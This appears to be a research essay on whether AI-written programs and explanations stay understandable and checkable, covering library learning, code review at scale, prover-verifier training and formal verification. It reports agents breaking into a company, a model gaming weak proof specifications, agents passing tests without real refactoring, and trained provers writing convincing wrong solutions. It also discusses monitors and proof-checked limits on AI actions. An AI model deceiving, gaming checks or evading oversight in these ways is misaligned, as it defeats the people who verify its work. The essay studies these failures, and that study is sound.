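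None of these readable models can handle nearly as many kinds of task as a language model. CLIPPER learns a new set of rules for every task, and it mostly failed on one with 55 possible answers. The language model that writes the rules can attempt all of these tasks itself, as well as summarize the medical notes and answer questions about them. Combining thousands of rule sets into one system wouldn't match that range, because the system would still need a component that could interpret each request well enough to choose the right set.

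A narrow program can still be the better choice for a narrow job. Kumar and colleagues mention METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into the company Hugging Face in 2026. The investigators needed to sort a large number of the agents' messages. They had found that language models sometimes described the agents' reasoning and deceptive behavior too charitably, so they worked with AI agents to write simple regular expressions instead of having a language model classify the messages directly. Anyone could check the regular expressions, which would treat every message the same way.

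## Do AI-written systems stay understandable as they grow?

A few regular expressions are easy to check, but an AI-written system with the abilities of a large network would need far more code. Someone would have to keep dividing that code into pieces with accurate descriptions, the step that Flint called factorization. Algorithms can now do some of this for collections of small programs. Coding agents have been less reliable on larger software, and they write code faster than people can read it.

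### Factorization as compression

A program can pass its tests whether it is divided into parts well or badly, so library learning scores the division by length. A library is a collection of functions that many programs can use. The algorithm looks for fragments that recur across a set of programs, and turns a fragment into a function if that makes the code shorter overall.

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2021, alternates between searching for programs that solve a set of tasks and adding fragments that the solutions share to its library. It can then use each fragment as a single building block, so it reaches complicated solutions sooner. However, it needs more than two months of processor time to learn a single subject. Stitch, a 2023 system by Bowers and colleagues, does only the library-building step but is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster at it. Like CORELS, it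 rejects a partial candidate as soon as no completion could beat the best one found so far.

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, describe the aim as finding the function f that minimizes

|f| + Σ |rewrite(p)|

where |f| is the length of the function's definition and the sum adds up the lengths of all the programs p once they use f. In one of their experiments, the tasks are edits to words, such as replacing a vowel with an s. The solutions therefore often contain the expression

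(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))

which has nine symbols, not counting brackets. Suppose ten programs contain it and each has six other symbols. Giving the expression a name nearly halves the total.

| | Symbols before | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "vowel" | 0 | 9 |
| Ten programs | 10 × 15 = 150 | 10 × 7 = 70 |
| Total | 150 | 79 |

A fragment of m symbols that occurs n times takes up mn symbols when written out each time, but m + n when defined once as a function and called by a one-symbol name. Later functions can build on earlier ones. For example, a consonant can be defined as "not vowel", which takes two symbols instead of ten. The result is a hierarchy of small parts, much as in Flint's definition of a comprehensible artifact.

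But the shortest collection isn't always the easiest to understand. If two tasks both happen to insert the letters "kt", a three-symbol expression for joining them occurs twice, and naming it saves one symbol even though "kt" isn't a useful idea. Missing a useful function is a more serious mistake. If a programmer moves forty lines into a separate function and uses it only once, the program gets slightly longer, so the formula would rule out the change. Yet the change gives her less to remember, which was Flint's reason for factorizing. Compression finds repeated code, but people also need to separate some code that isn't repeated.

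### Naming the pieces

Stitch numbers its functions instead of naming them, and reading DreamCoder's libraries requires knowing both the subject and a mathematical notation for functions. Grand and colleagues added a language model that takes each new function, along with examples of its use, and writes a name and a short description. The model named the expression above "vowel_regex" and used that name when describing later functions.

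They also tested whether these names help a language model solve new tasks. On the word-editing tasks, the model solved 76% on average with no library. With a library of numbered functions it solved only 53%, apparently because it couldn't determine when to use them, and adding names and descriptions raised this to 63%. On drawing tasks, names made no difference. The complete system, which also searches systematically through possible programs, solved 77% of the word-editing tasks and 49% of the drawing tasks, compared with 32% of the drawing tasks for the model alone. The library therefore seems to have helped most with drawing, although results there varied a lot between runs.

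Some of the language model's names and descriptions were poor. It named two functions for drawing polygons after their loops and rotations, without mentioning polygons. It also described a length as doubling when it was constant. Because the model named the functions in sequence, it sometimes reused an accurate phrase from one function for another that it didn't fit. In a large library, an inaccurate description of one function could spread this way to every function built on it.

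### From small programs to repositories

These systems worked on tiny programs in specialized languages. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, applied the idea to ordinary Python. Their method, Librarian, groups similar programs, asks a language model for several ways of rewriting each group around shared functions, and keeps the one that minimizes

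−log p(L) − Σ log p(r | L)

where L is the library, r is a rewritten program, and p is the probability that a language model assigns to the text. Any version that passes fewer tests than the original is out.

This formula measures length differently from Stitch's. A line adds little length if the language model assigns it a high probability, so a cryptic abbreviation can add more than a longer but conventional phrase. This is closer to Flint's suggestion of measuring a description in concepts the reader already knows, with a language model trained on human code in place of the reader.

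Librarian reduced this measure by 47% on collections of 30 solutions to programming-competition problems. The rewritten programs passed 91% of their tests, six percentage points more than the originals. A typical library had about ten functions, each called about five times on average, but 38% of the functions were used only once. Four of the researchers also compared pairs of rewritten programs without knowing the scores, and their preferences agreed better with this measure than with the others they tried. This comparison is weak evidence that code that is shorter by this measure is easier to understand, because it covered only 19 problems and the judges had designed the method.

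Kovačič and colleagues then asked coding agents to move shared code out of whole software projects. The agents mostly made things worse. The measure rose by 20% to 80% for pairs of projects averaging about 6,400 lines each, and to between about two and nine times its original value for groups of much smaller projects. Claude Code sometimes wrote a shared library, imported it into a project, and then wrote the same functions again inside the project. The researchers suspect that some agents had learned only to pass tests, which the original code already did.

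The agents used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so these failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. A newer model did better even within the study. On the competition programs, Claude Code made the collections 7% longer with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 23% shorter with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Libraries that agents write for each other

A more recent experiment tests whether agents can design a library from scratch. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, gave an agent a list of what a library must be able to do, without saying how to organize it. One task was a library for reading the options that a user types after a command. Three less capable agents then used the finished library to write programs. The researchers scored each program as

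(share of tests passed)² × simplicity

where simplicity compares the program's length and complexity with those of an expert's solution. A program that passes every test but is 1.5 times as long and complex as the expert's scores 0.67.

The table shows average results over 15 libraries and 242 programming problems, with simplicity and scores out of 100.

| Who wrote the library | Tests passed | Simplicity | Score |
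|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | 48.9 |
| Human programmers | 85.4% | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 58.7 | 45.1 |
| Nobody (no library) | 86.4% | 46.3 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 42.0 | 31.2 |

The share of tests passed hardly changed, even with no library, so tests alone would not have distinguished a good design from a bad one. The best agent's libraries were slightly more useful than human-written ones. But on 11 of the 15 tasks, the agents reproduced the main ideas of the existing human library, which they had presumably learned in training, so the experiment is weaker evidence that agents can find good ways to divide up a system nobody has built before.

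The agents' machine learning methods are similarly conventional. *When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) broke human methods for six tasks into standard modules, such as how a method processes its data, and tried to describe the agents' methods in the same terms. This worked for 96.8% of them, and nearly half matched an existing human method in every module. The 96.8% can include new ideas, because the researchers added an option to a module when an agent's choice fitted that module's role. Still, people who know the field would recognize most of these designs. This partly answers the worry that an AI system might design something as strange to us as a smartphone would be to Newton. But if a module is a trained network, recognizing its role doesn't explain how it works inside.

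Agents may also stop copying human designs when they have a reason to. Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that only coding agents would use its library, and had it test the design on other agents. The share of function names in common with the human library fell from 19.4% to 13.4%. In the library for reading options, single calls that did a whole task replaced chains of smaller ones. The programs that used these libraries became simpler, but the study measured only those programs, not the code inside the libraries. A library with convenient functions could therefore score well even if the code behind them was tangled. Orlanski and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't cover maintainability.

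### Coupling complexity

Whether someone can safely change a system depends less on its length than on how many things they have to consider at once. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng uses the term "coupling complexity" for the number of interacting rules, tests, states and past lessons that someone must consider when making an update. He says that 80 lines that all affect one another may be "a time bomb", while 500 lines in clean modules may be easy to maintain.

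A rough count suggests that a short program whose lines all interact can be harder to understand than a longer one divided into modules. Eighty lines that all interact form 3,160 pairs. If 500 lines are divided into ten modules of 50 that interact only through a few well-defined functions, someone editing one module has to consider at most 1,225 pairs of lines, plus the module's connections to the other nine. Weng's Breakout program had a small-scale problem with interacting parts when its rule for freeing a trapped ball interfered with hitting the last few bricks.

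Weng argues that a system of rules stays maintainable only if it both absorbs feedback, by adding a rule or test for each new failure, and compresses its history, by replacing accumulated patches with something simpler. These operations correspond to Flint's construction and factorization. A system that only absorbs feedback eventually becomes what programmers call a "big ball of mud", which nobody dares to change. Weng presents these ideas as working hypotheses, and he has no way yet to calculate coupling complexity for a real program.

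He defines the limit by what a coding agent can maintain, and that limit can rise in two ways. Better modules, tests and recordings of failures help both people and agents, because they reduce how much either has to keep in mind. A stronger model, a longer context or a better memory helps only the agent. As models improve, an agent may therefore be able to maintain a system that no person can follow. It will also have less need to simplify the code for its own use, so somebody would have to make human comprehension a separate goal.

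### When people can't keep up with the code

Companies already have trouble reading the code their AI agents write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts it. In June 2025, an executive at the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year.

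| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. If the percentages cover the same period, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

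He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these results measure whether the code works. As He and colleagues point out, such measures can miss a loss of maintainability, and code that works can still be hard to understand.

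Starting to use AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase could be chance. This difference fits Weng's account if old code has more hidden connections. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new repositories, so other companies may see smaller gains.

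Studies that look at maintainability more directly disagree. *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, found no penalty when later developers extended code written with AI help, according to He and colleagues. But *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, an earlier study that He also led, found that adopting the AI coding tool Cursor made open-source projects more complex in the long term. Popescu and colleagues found that people and agents later rewrote agent-written code more often than other code. Martin-Lopez and colleagues found that AI help weakened developers' understanding of their own code.

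These findings may be compatible. Each piece of AI-written code could be as easy to extend as a person's, while the whole project becomes harder to understand because it accumulates code faster.

The pace can be much faster than at He's company. Jarred Sumner's account of porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, describes 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. At five seconds per line, a person would need about 68 hours to read one day's output. A port is safer than a system that does something new, because the old program shows what the new one should do and tests can compare the two.

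### Is a model with 50,000 lines of features interpretable?

Poesia and Sampaio describe the features and predictions of their LeaPR models as easy to inspect and understand, but the largest chess models use up to 50,000 lines of feature code. They consider these programs some of the largest that AI had written without human help, and say modularity made that size possible. A person can check whether the function for advanced pawns works without reading the hundreds of others. At five seconds per line, one person could read all 50,000 lines in about two working weeks.

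The main obstacle is how the model combines the features. A person can follow one prediction through a single decision tree even if the whole tree is far too large to read. A tree with 20 questions on each path can have about a million endings, but any one case involves only 20 questions. If each path in LeaPR's 500 trees has ten questions, following one prediction means answering 5,000 questions and then averaging the trees' results. In Flint's terms, the trees are glue, and the model has too much glue to count as comprehensible, although its parts do.

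Library learning could probably shorten the feature code, since many chess features are likely to repeat steps such as counting pieces, but it wouldn't simplify the 500 trees. A smaller forest would be easier to follow but might predict less accurately. Readable features can still expose mistakes when the whole system is hard to follow, as they did with the bird photographs.

A stricter test would be to have people predict a program's answer on a new case, or correct one mistake without causing another. Researchers could repeat this with increasingly large programs to see where people start to fail. The measures discussed so far are less direct. Librarian's judges chose between two versions of a program, and Orlanski's experiment tested how well other agents could use a library. A program could do well on both measures and still behave in ways the person responsible for it doesn't expect.

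### Leaving the reading to machines

An AI system could do the reading instead, as it already does for most changes at He's company. But researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers, according to He and colleagues. The experiments on libraries provide some evidence of how carefully agents read. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a human-written library and only brief instructions, it never opened the library in 24% of trials. It tended to search for function names it expected, and it never saw 36% of the library's functions and other named parts that the expert solutions used. More detailed instructions reduced this to 5%.

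An agent that reads code by looking for familiar names will do best when the code is conventional. It may miss more in a system with an original design, where people would need its help most. A model reviewing code it wrote might also repeat its own mistakes. These problems may shrink as models improve, and a company can reduce them by using several different models and telling them to read all of the code.

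Machine reading can replace human reading for some purposes. It doesn't matter whether a person or a machine finds a bug, and a formal proof can check code when somebody can state exactly what the code should do. But if people want to know how a system works, the AI reader gives them another explanation, which they need some way to check.

They can do this without reading the whole program if the AI reader points to the lines behind a particular answer, as Cyc does with its rules. A person might then read 50 lines out of 50,000. This works only if those 50 lines determine the answer, which is much more likely in a well-factored program than in a tangled one. Factorization would therefore still matter in a system that nobody reads in full.

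## Are the explanations true when an opaque model writes them?

An AI system could point a person to the right 50 lines of a program but describe them wrongly. When a coding agent explains its work, the code and the explanation both come from a neural network that nobody can read. Christiano raised a version of this problem in reply to Flint in 2020, before coding agents existed. Flint and his critics disagree most about what design is when they discuss this problem.

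### Whether an artifact works because of its story

Christiano asked whether an artifact works because of the story behind it, as in design, or because it was selected by an evaluation, as in search. An engineer designing a bridge calculates the load on each beam and chooses beams that can carry it. If her calculation were badly wrong, the bridge would probably fall, so the calculation is part of the reason it stands. Training produces a network that scores well, and an explanation written afterwards can be completely false without affecting how well the network works.

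Flint wanted an automated designer to produce an artifact together with the story that explains it, but Christiano doubted that this alone would help. A computer could generate a million pairs of networks and descriptions and keep the pair with the best combined score, but the description still wouldn't be the reason the network works. Christiano thought this might be about as bad for safety as adding an explanation at the end.

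He admitted that the distinction isn't clean. People usually test a design and revise it a few times, so the design works partly because of evaluation. Engineers also copy things that worked before, and may be searching through ideas without knowing it. A story is also a kind of artifact, which somebody had to find by search or design.

Flint replied that he hadn't thought of the story as causing anything. An instruction manual doesn't make an air conditioner work, and the manufacturer may have written it after building the machine. The manual just has to give a true account of how the machine works. But he accepted that a search over pairs couldn't tell a true manual from a false one.

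Flint is right that a story can be true without causing anything, but Christiano's question still matters because a story the engineer built from is more likely to be true. If it is false, something usually breaks and she corrects it, as Flint did when he discovered what his error code really meant. Nothing forces anyone to correct a story that played no part in the construction.

Coding agents fall somewhere in between. When Weng's agent diagnosed the trapped Breakout ball and added a rule to free it, the score rose. If the diagnosis had been wrong, the rule probably wouldn't have helped, so the program seems to work partly for the reason the agent gave. The agent may have kept the exact numbers in the rule, such as a shift of 12 pixels, only because they scored well.

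### The planetary-motion example

Flint used an imaginary example to explain why Christiano worried about rewarding good explanations. Suppose people had invented machine learning before discovering Newton's laws. They record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a network that predicts future positions very accurately. The network has presumably learned something equivalent to the law of gravity, but nobody can read the law from its weights.

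They might then train the network to describe in words what makes the planets move. They can check its predictions against the sky, but they have no correct description to compare with its words. The best they can do is reward descriptions that seem short and plausible, for example with

reward = accuracy of the predictions + λ × plausibility of the description

where λ sets how much plausibility counts. Imagine that the network can offer two descriptions. One is true, and states that the sun and planets pull on one another across empty space. The other is false, and states that turning circles carry each planet around. Several of Newton's contemporaries found the first idea absurd, so the judges might give it 0.6 for plausibility and the second 0.8. If the predictions score 0.99 in both cases and λ is 0.1, the true description earns 1.05 and the false one 1.07. Training would then favor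 the false one.

The predictions can be equally good in both cases because the network doesn't use the description to make them. One way to expose the false description is to make predictions from it alone. Someone could try to calculate the path of a newly discovered comet from the description, but circles fitted to Mars would be no help. Gao and colleagues similarly tested one of their explanations by using it to predict that their model would fail on long lists.

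This test works only when people can observe the outcome. Christiano contrasts predicting what a person will say, which someone can later check, with predicting what she is thinking. He calls the second kind "inaccessible information". Whether an AI system is honest may be inaccessible too, and Flint concluded that people would need to look inside the system to find out. Having a language model judge the descriptions doesn't solve this, since GPT-4o gave good marks to printed equations that left out part of the model they described.

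### Programs, comments and reasons

An explanation of code is easier to check than an explanation of a network's weights. Suppose a coding agent writes a loop that waits for a new project and eventually gives up, like the one in Flint's cloud tool. The agent adds the comment "gives up after 30 seconds", but the code makes 30 attempts ten seconds apart, so it waits for about five minutes.

The code determines what the program does, and anyone who reads it carefully can find the five-minute limit. The comment is false, and deleting it would not change how the program runs. The agent's reason for choosing 30 attempts is harder to discover. It may have copied the number from a similar program or found that shorter waits failed. If asked, the agent will give an explanation, but that explanation could be a plausible guess about its own behavior.

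Language models sometimes write false descriptions of code, such as some of the function descriptions in the experiments by Grand and colleagues and the misleading heading on HingeEBM's printout. A person can detect these mistakes by comparing the words with the code, which people in the planetary example can't do. But a programmer who has to read forty lines to check a one-sentence summary saves no work herself, though people who later rely on her check do.

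A false comment can also do damage later, because agents read what earlier agents wrote. Weng's agents kept notes on failed approaches. If an agent blamed the wrong part of a program for a low score in one of these notes, later agents might never try that part again. The explanation would affect the program, as Christiano wanted, but by making it worse.

Nobody can check the agent's reasons in this way. The subject knowledge behind CLIPPER's rules, for example, stays in the language model. A bank can see that a rule selects people aged 30 or over without knowing why the model chose 30. The reason matters if the bank wants to use the rule in another country, where it might not work if it was based on a memory of this data set rather than a general fact about careers.

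### Training a model to write checkable answers

One response is to train a model to give reasons that others can check, whether or not those were its own reasons. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that a language model trained only to get the right answer became much more accurate, but its written solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

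To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A large model called the prover writes solutions, and a much smaller one called the verifier estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is

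c × h × V′ if V′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise

where c is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and h is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A wrong solution with a V′ of 0.8 therefore costs a helpful prover 0.8 but earns a sneaky prover 0.8. In the next round, the researchers train a new verifier on examples that include these deceptions, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

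After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the solutions were correct much more often. But the prover reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% when the researchers trained it for correct answers alone, so its gain was only about half as large. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

The experiment also tested an attack similar to the planetary example, in which the researchers rewarded a prover only for being convincing, not for being correct. When the verifier had used a thousandth as much training compute as the prover, this attack could push the prover's accuracy below 20% in the early rounds. When the verifier had used a hundredth as much, none of the attacks succeeded after the initial round, at least within 8,000 training steps. Rewarding plausibility alone can therefore produce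 persuasive falsehoods, but a stronger verifier trained on earlier deceptions is harder to fool.

When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. Poor settings may have caused this, or the method may fail when the AI system is far more capable than whatever checks it. The method also needs problems with known answers, and it produces a model that is good at deception. In a pilot study, people found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot as training went on, though the researchers warn that the study had design flaws.

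### Separating the answer from the argument

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model, the solver, only to get correct answers, then training another, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a verifier could check it. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. They used much smaller models than OpenAI's and got these results on 1,024 test problems.

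| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, as in the earlier method | 22.3% |

The translator preserved nearly all of the solver's accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check its solutions more easily. They also suggest that the single prover scored low partly because it had no chance to work through a problem before writing its proof, so the difference between 56.9% and 22.3% may not come entirely from using two models.

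Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver. The translation doesn't have to follow the solver's reasoning, so it is a post-hoc explanation of the kind that Rudin and Flint criticize. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and on those a faithful translation has to support a wrong answer. The training reduces this danger by penalizing translations that make the solver's wrong answers convincing.

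Kirchner and colleagues accept that their method doesn't reveal how a model thinks. They define a legible solution as one that someone can check without considering how the model reached it, and they consider correctness more important than understanding in high-stakes settings. This approach is reasonable for a math problem, because a valid derivation establishes the answer no matter who wrote it or why. It is less helpful for predicting how a system will behave on new problems, since the system may not use the same method again.

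### Proofs that need no trust in their author

A formal proof is a stronger check, because an ordinary program, not a trained network, verifies it. The program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using such proofs to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. They argue that anyone can check a proof with little computation and without trusting the system that wrote it, since even a very intelligent system can't prove a false theorem.

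Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing a specification of what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. AI systems would do most of this, but people would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. They expect that the resulting programs generally won't be neural networks, whose insides seem too messy to verify. Their plan is close to Flint's automated design, except that it relies more on proofs than on readable explanations. They would also build hardware that refuses to run a program without a suitable proof.

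In Flint's terms, a specification is a story whose accuracy a machine can check. The search over pairs lacked such a check. With one, a computer could generate millions of programs and proofs at random, and any pair that passed would be safe to believe, however it was found. But the proof covers only what the specification mentions.

The sorting program shows how easily people can leave a requirement out of a specification. If the specification requires only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. Any program proved to meet both requirements sorts correctly.

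### Proofs of the wrong thing

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) found that a language model learned to exploit such gaps. Tan used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and rewarded the model when its programs passed. The average reward on new problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. An average of 1 would mean that every program passed, and programs that ran but failed the proof check earned partial credit.

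When Tan inspected some of the programs, he found that many were very short. One specification required only that the result should not be negative, so the model wrote a program that always returned 0. Another specification included a function that calculated the required area from a and b,

a × b − a − b + 1

and the model's program simply called that function. The second program is correct, so it is a problem only for someone who wants to teach the model to solve such tasks. The first is useless despite having a valid proof.

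Tan then used another language model to filter the 2,334 Dafny problems in a larger collection, removing those that were too easy, gave away too much of the answer or had unfaithful specifications. In training on the remaining 1,149, the average reward peaked at only 0.247 and later fell to 0.097. Some of the difference comes from deliberately choosing harder problems, so its size doesn't measure how much of the earlier success came from weak specifications.

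That collection comes from *A benchmark for vericoding* by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), who tested how often language models could write a program and prove that it met a given specification. They gave each of nine models at least five attempts at each problem and showed it the checker's error messages after each failure. Besides Dafny, they used Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and Lean, which mathematicians also use to check proofs.

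| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Current models probably do better. The best single model's score on an older Dafny test rose from 68% to 89% in little more than a year. In that test, the program already exists and the model only has to help the checker complete the proof. But most of the problems Bursuc and colleagues used take fewer than 100 lines to solve. Tan also built a test from a real cryptography library, where the proofs depend on many other parts of the project, and reports that early results on it were still weak in May 2026.

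Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful programs and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. In these cases, roughly a quarter of the sample, the proofs were valid but didn't establish the intended property.

Better models can write more proofs. A verified program often has three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, but nobody needs to read those lines because the checker verifies them. People still have to read the specification and decide whether it expresses what they want. Tan mentions a large mathematical project in which experts needed a month just to translate the statement of one important theorem into Lean.

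For many tasks, such as recognizing cats in photographs, nobody knows how to write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize that a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct is hard to formalize, and suggest starting with easier ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They think this is easy to specify. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so even this specification may allow break-ins it was meant to prevent.

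Wentworth's point about labels also applies to proofs. A proof could show that a robot always stops when a variable called "child_ahead" is true, but not that the variable is true whenever a child is ahead.

### A readable controller from an opaque designer

People may not need to know why an AI system designed something if they can check the result. For example, nobody can fully explain the weights that the agent chose for the turbulent channel's flow controller. But the controller's last step caps the size of every action, so an engineer can see that no sensor reading can push an action past the cap. This is the sort of invariant Flint wanted, and it doesn't depend on the agent's reasons.

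The agent also stops running once the controller is finished. The controller won't develop new aims or behave differently because someone phrases a request unusually. If the fluid or the sensors change, the engineer may not know which numbers depended on the old conditions and would have to test to find out. The same inconvenience can arise when a human designer leaves a company without writing down the reasons for a decision.

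This reassurance depends on the controller being small. In a program of 50,000 lines, an agent could leave a serious flaw that no reader notices. If the agent had learned to hide flaws, ordinary tests would be less reliable, because people usually write them to catch accidental mistakes. The risk would be greater if the same agent had written the tests. A proof would still rule out any flaw that violated the specification.

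### A general assistant

A general assistant is harder to check because people keep giving it new kinds of tasks. It could contain a language model, but then an important part of the finished system would be opaque. Alternatively, an opaque model could write a new readable program for every request, but the assistant would then always depend on that model, and people would have to check the programs as fast as the model wrote them.

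Checking each program might not be enough either. Suppose someone asks the assistant to find a flight, and it writes twenty lines of code that compare three airlines and choose the cheapest ticket. The code is correct and its comments are accurate, but a fourth airline has a cheaper ticket, and the code doesn't show why the assistant left it out. It may have had no information about that airline, or its training may have biased it toward the others. The user could ask about the omission only if she already knew about the fourth airline.

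One of Flint's readers suspected that automated design would end up much like the attempts to rescue search that Flint had hoped to move beyond. Search would still build the system, and people would need AI systems to help them analyze the result. This seems right for a general assistant. Readable programs give people more to inspect than a network's weights do, but a trained model still chooses which program to write. If developers tried to fix that by rewarding the assistant for giving good reasons, they would face the planetary problem again, and the assistant might learn to satisfy whatever tool they used to measure its honesty.

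Tegmark and Omohundro offer a partial solution: requiring even an opaque system to prove that its proposed actions are safe. A small verified program could check the assistant's actions before they took effect, and block any payment above $500 or any attempt to delete files outside one folder. People could then rely on those limits without understanding the assistant. But the limits would cover only actions that somebody had thought to forbid and could define precisely. They could cap the price of a flight without ensuring that the assistant chose the one its user would have wanted.
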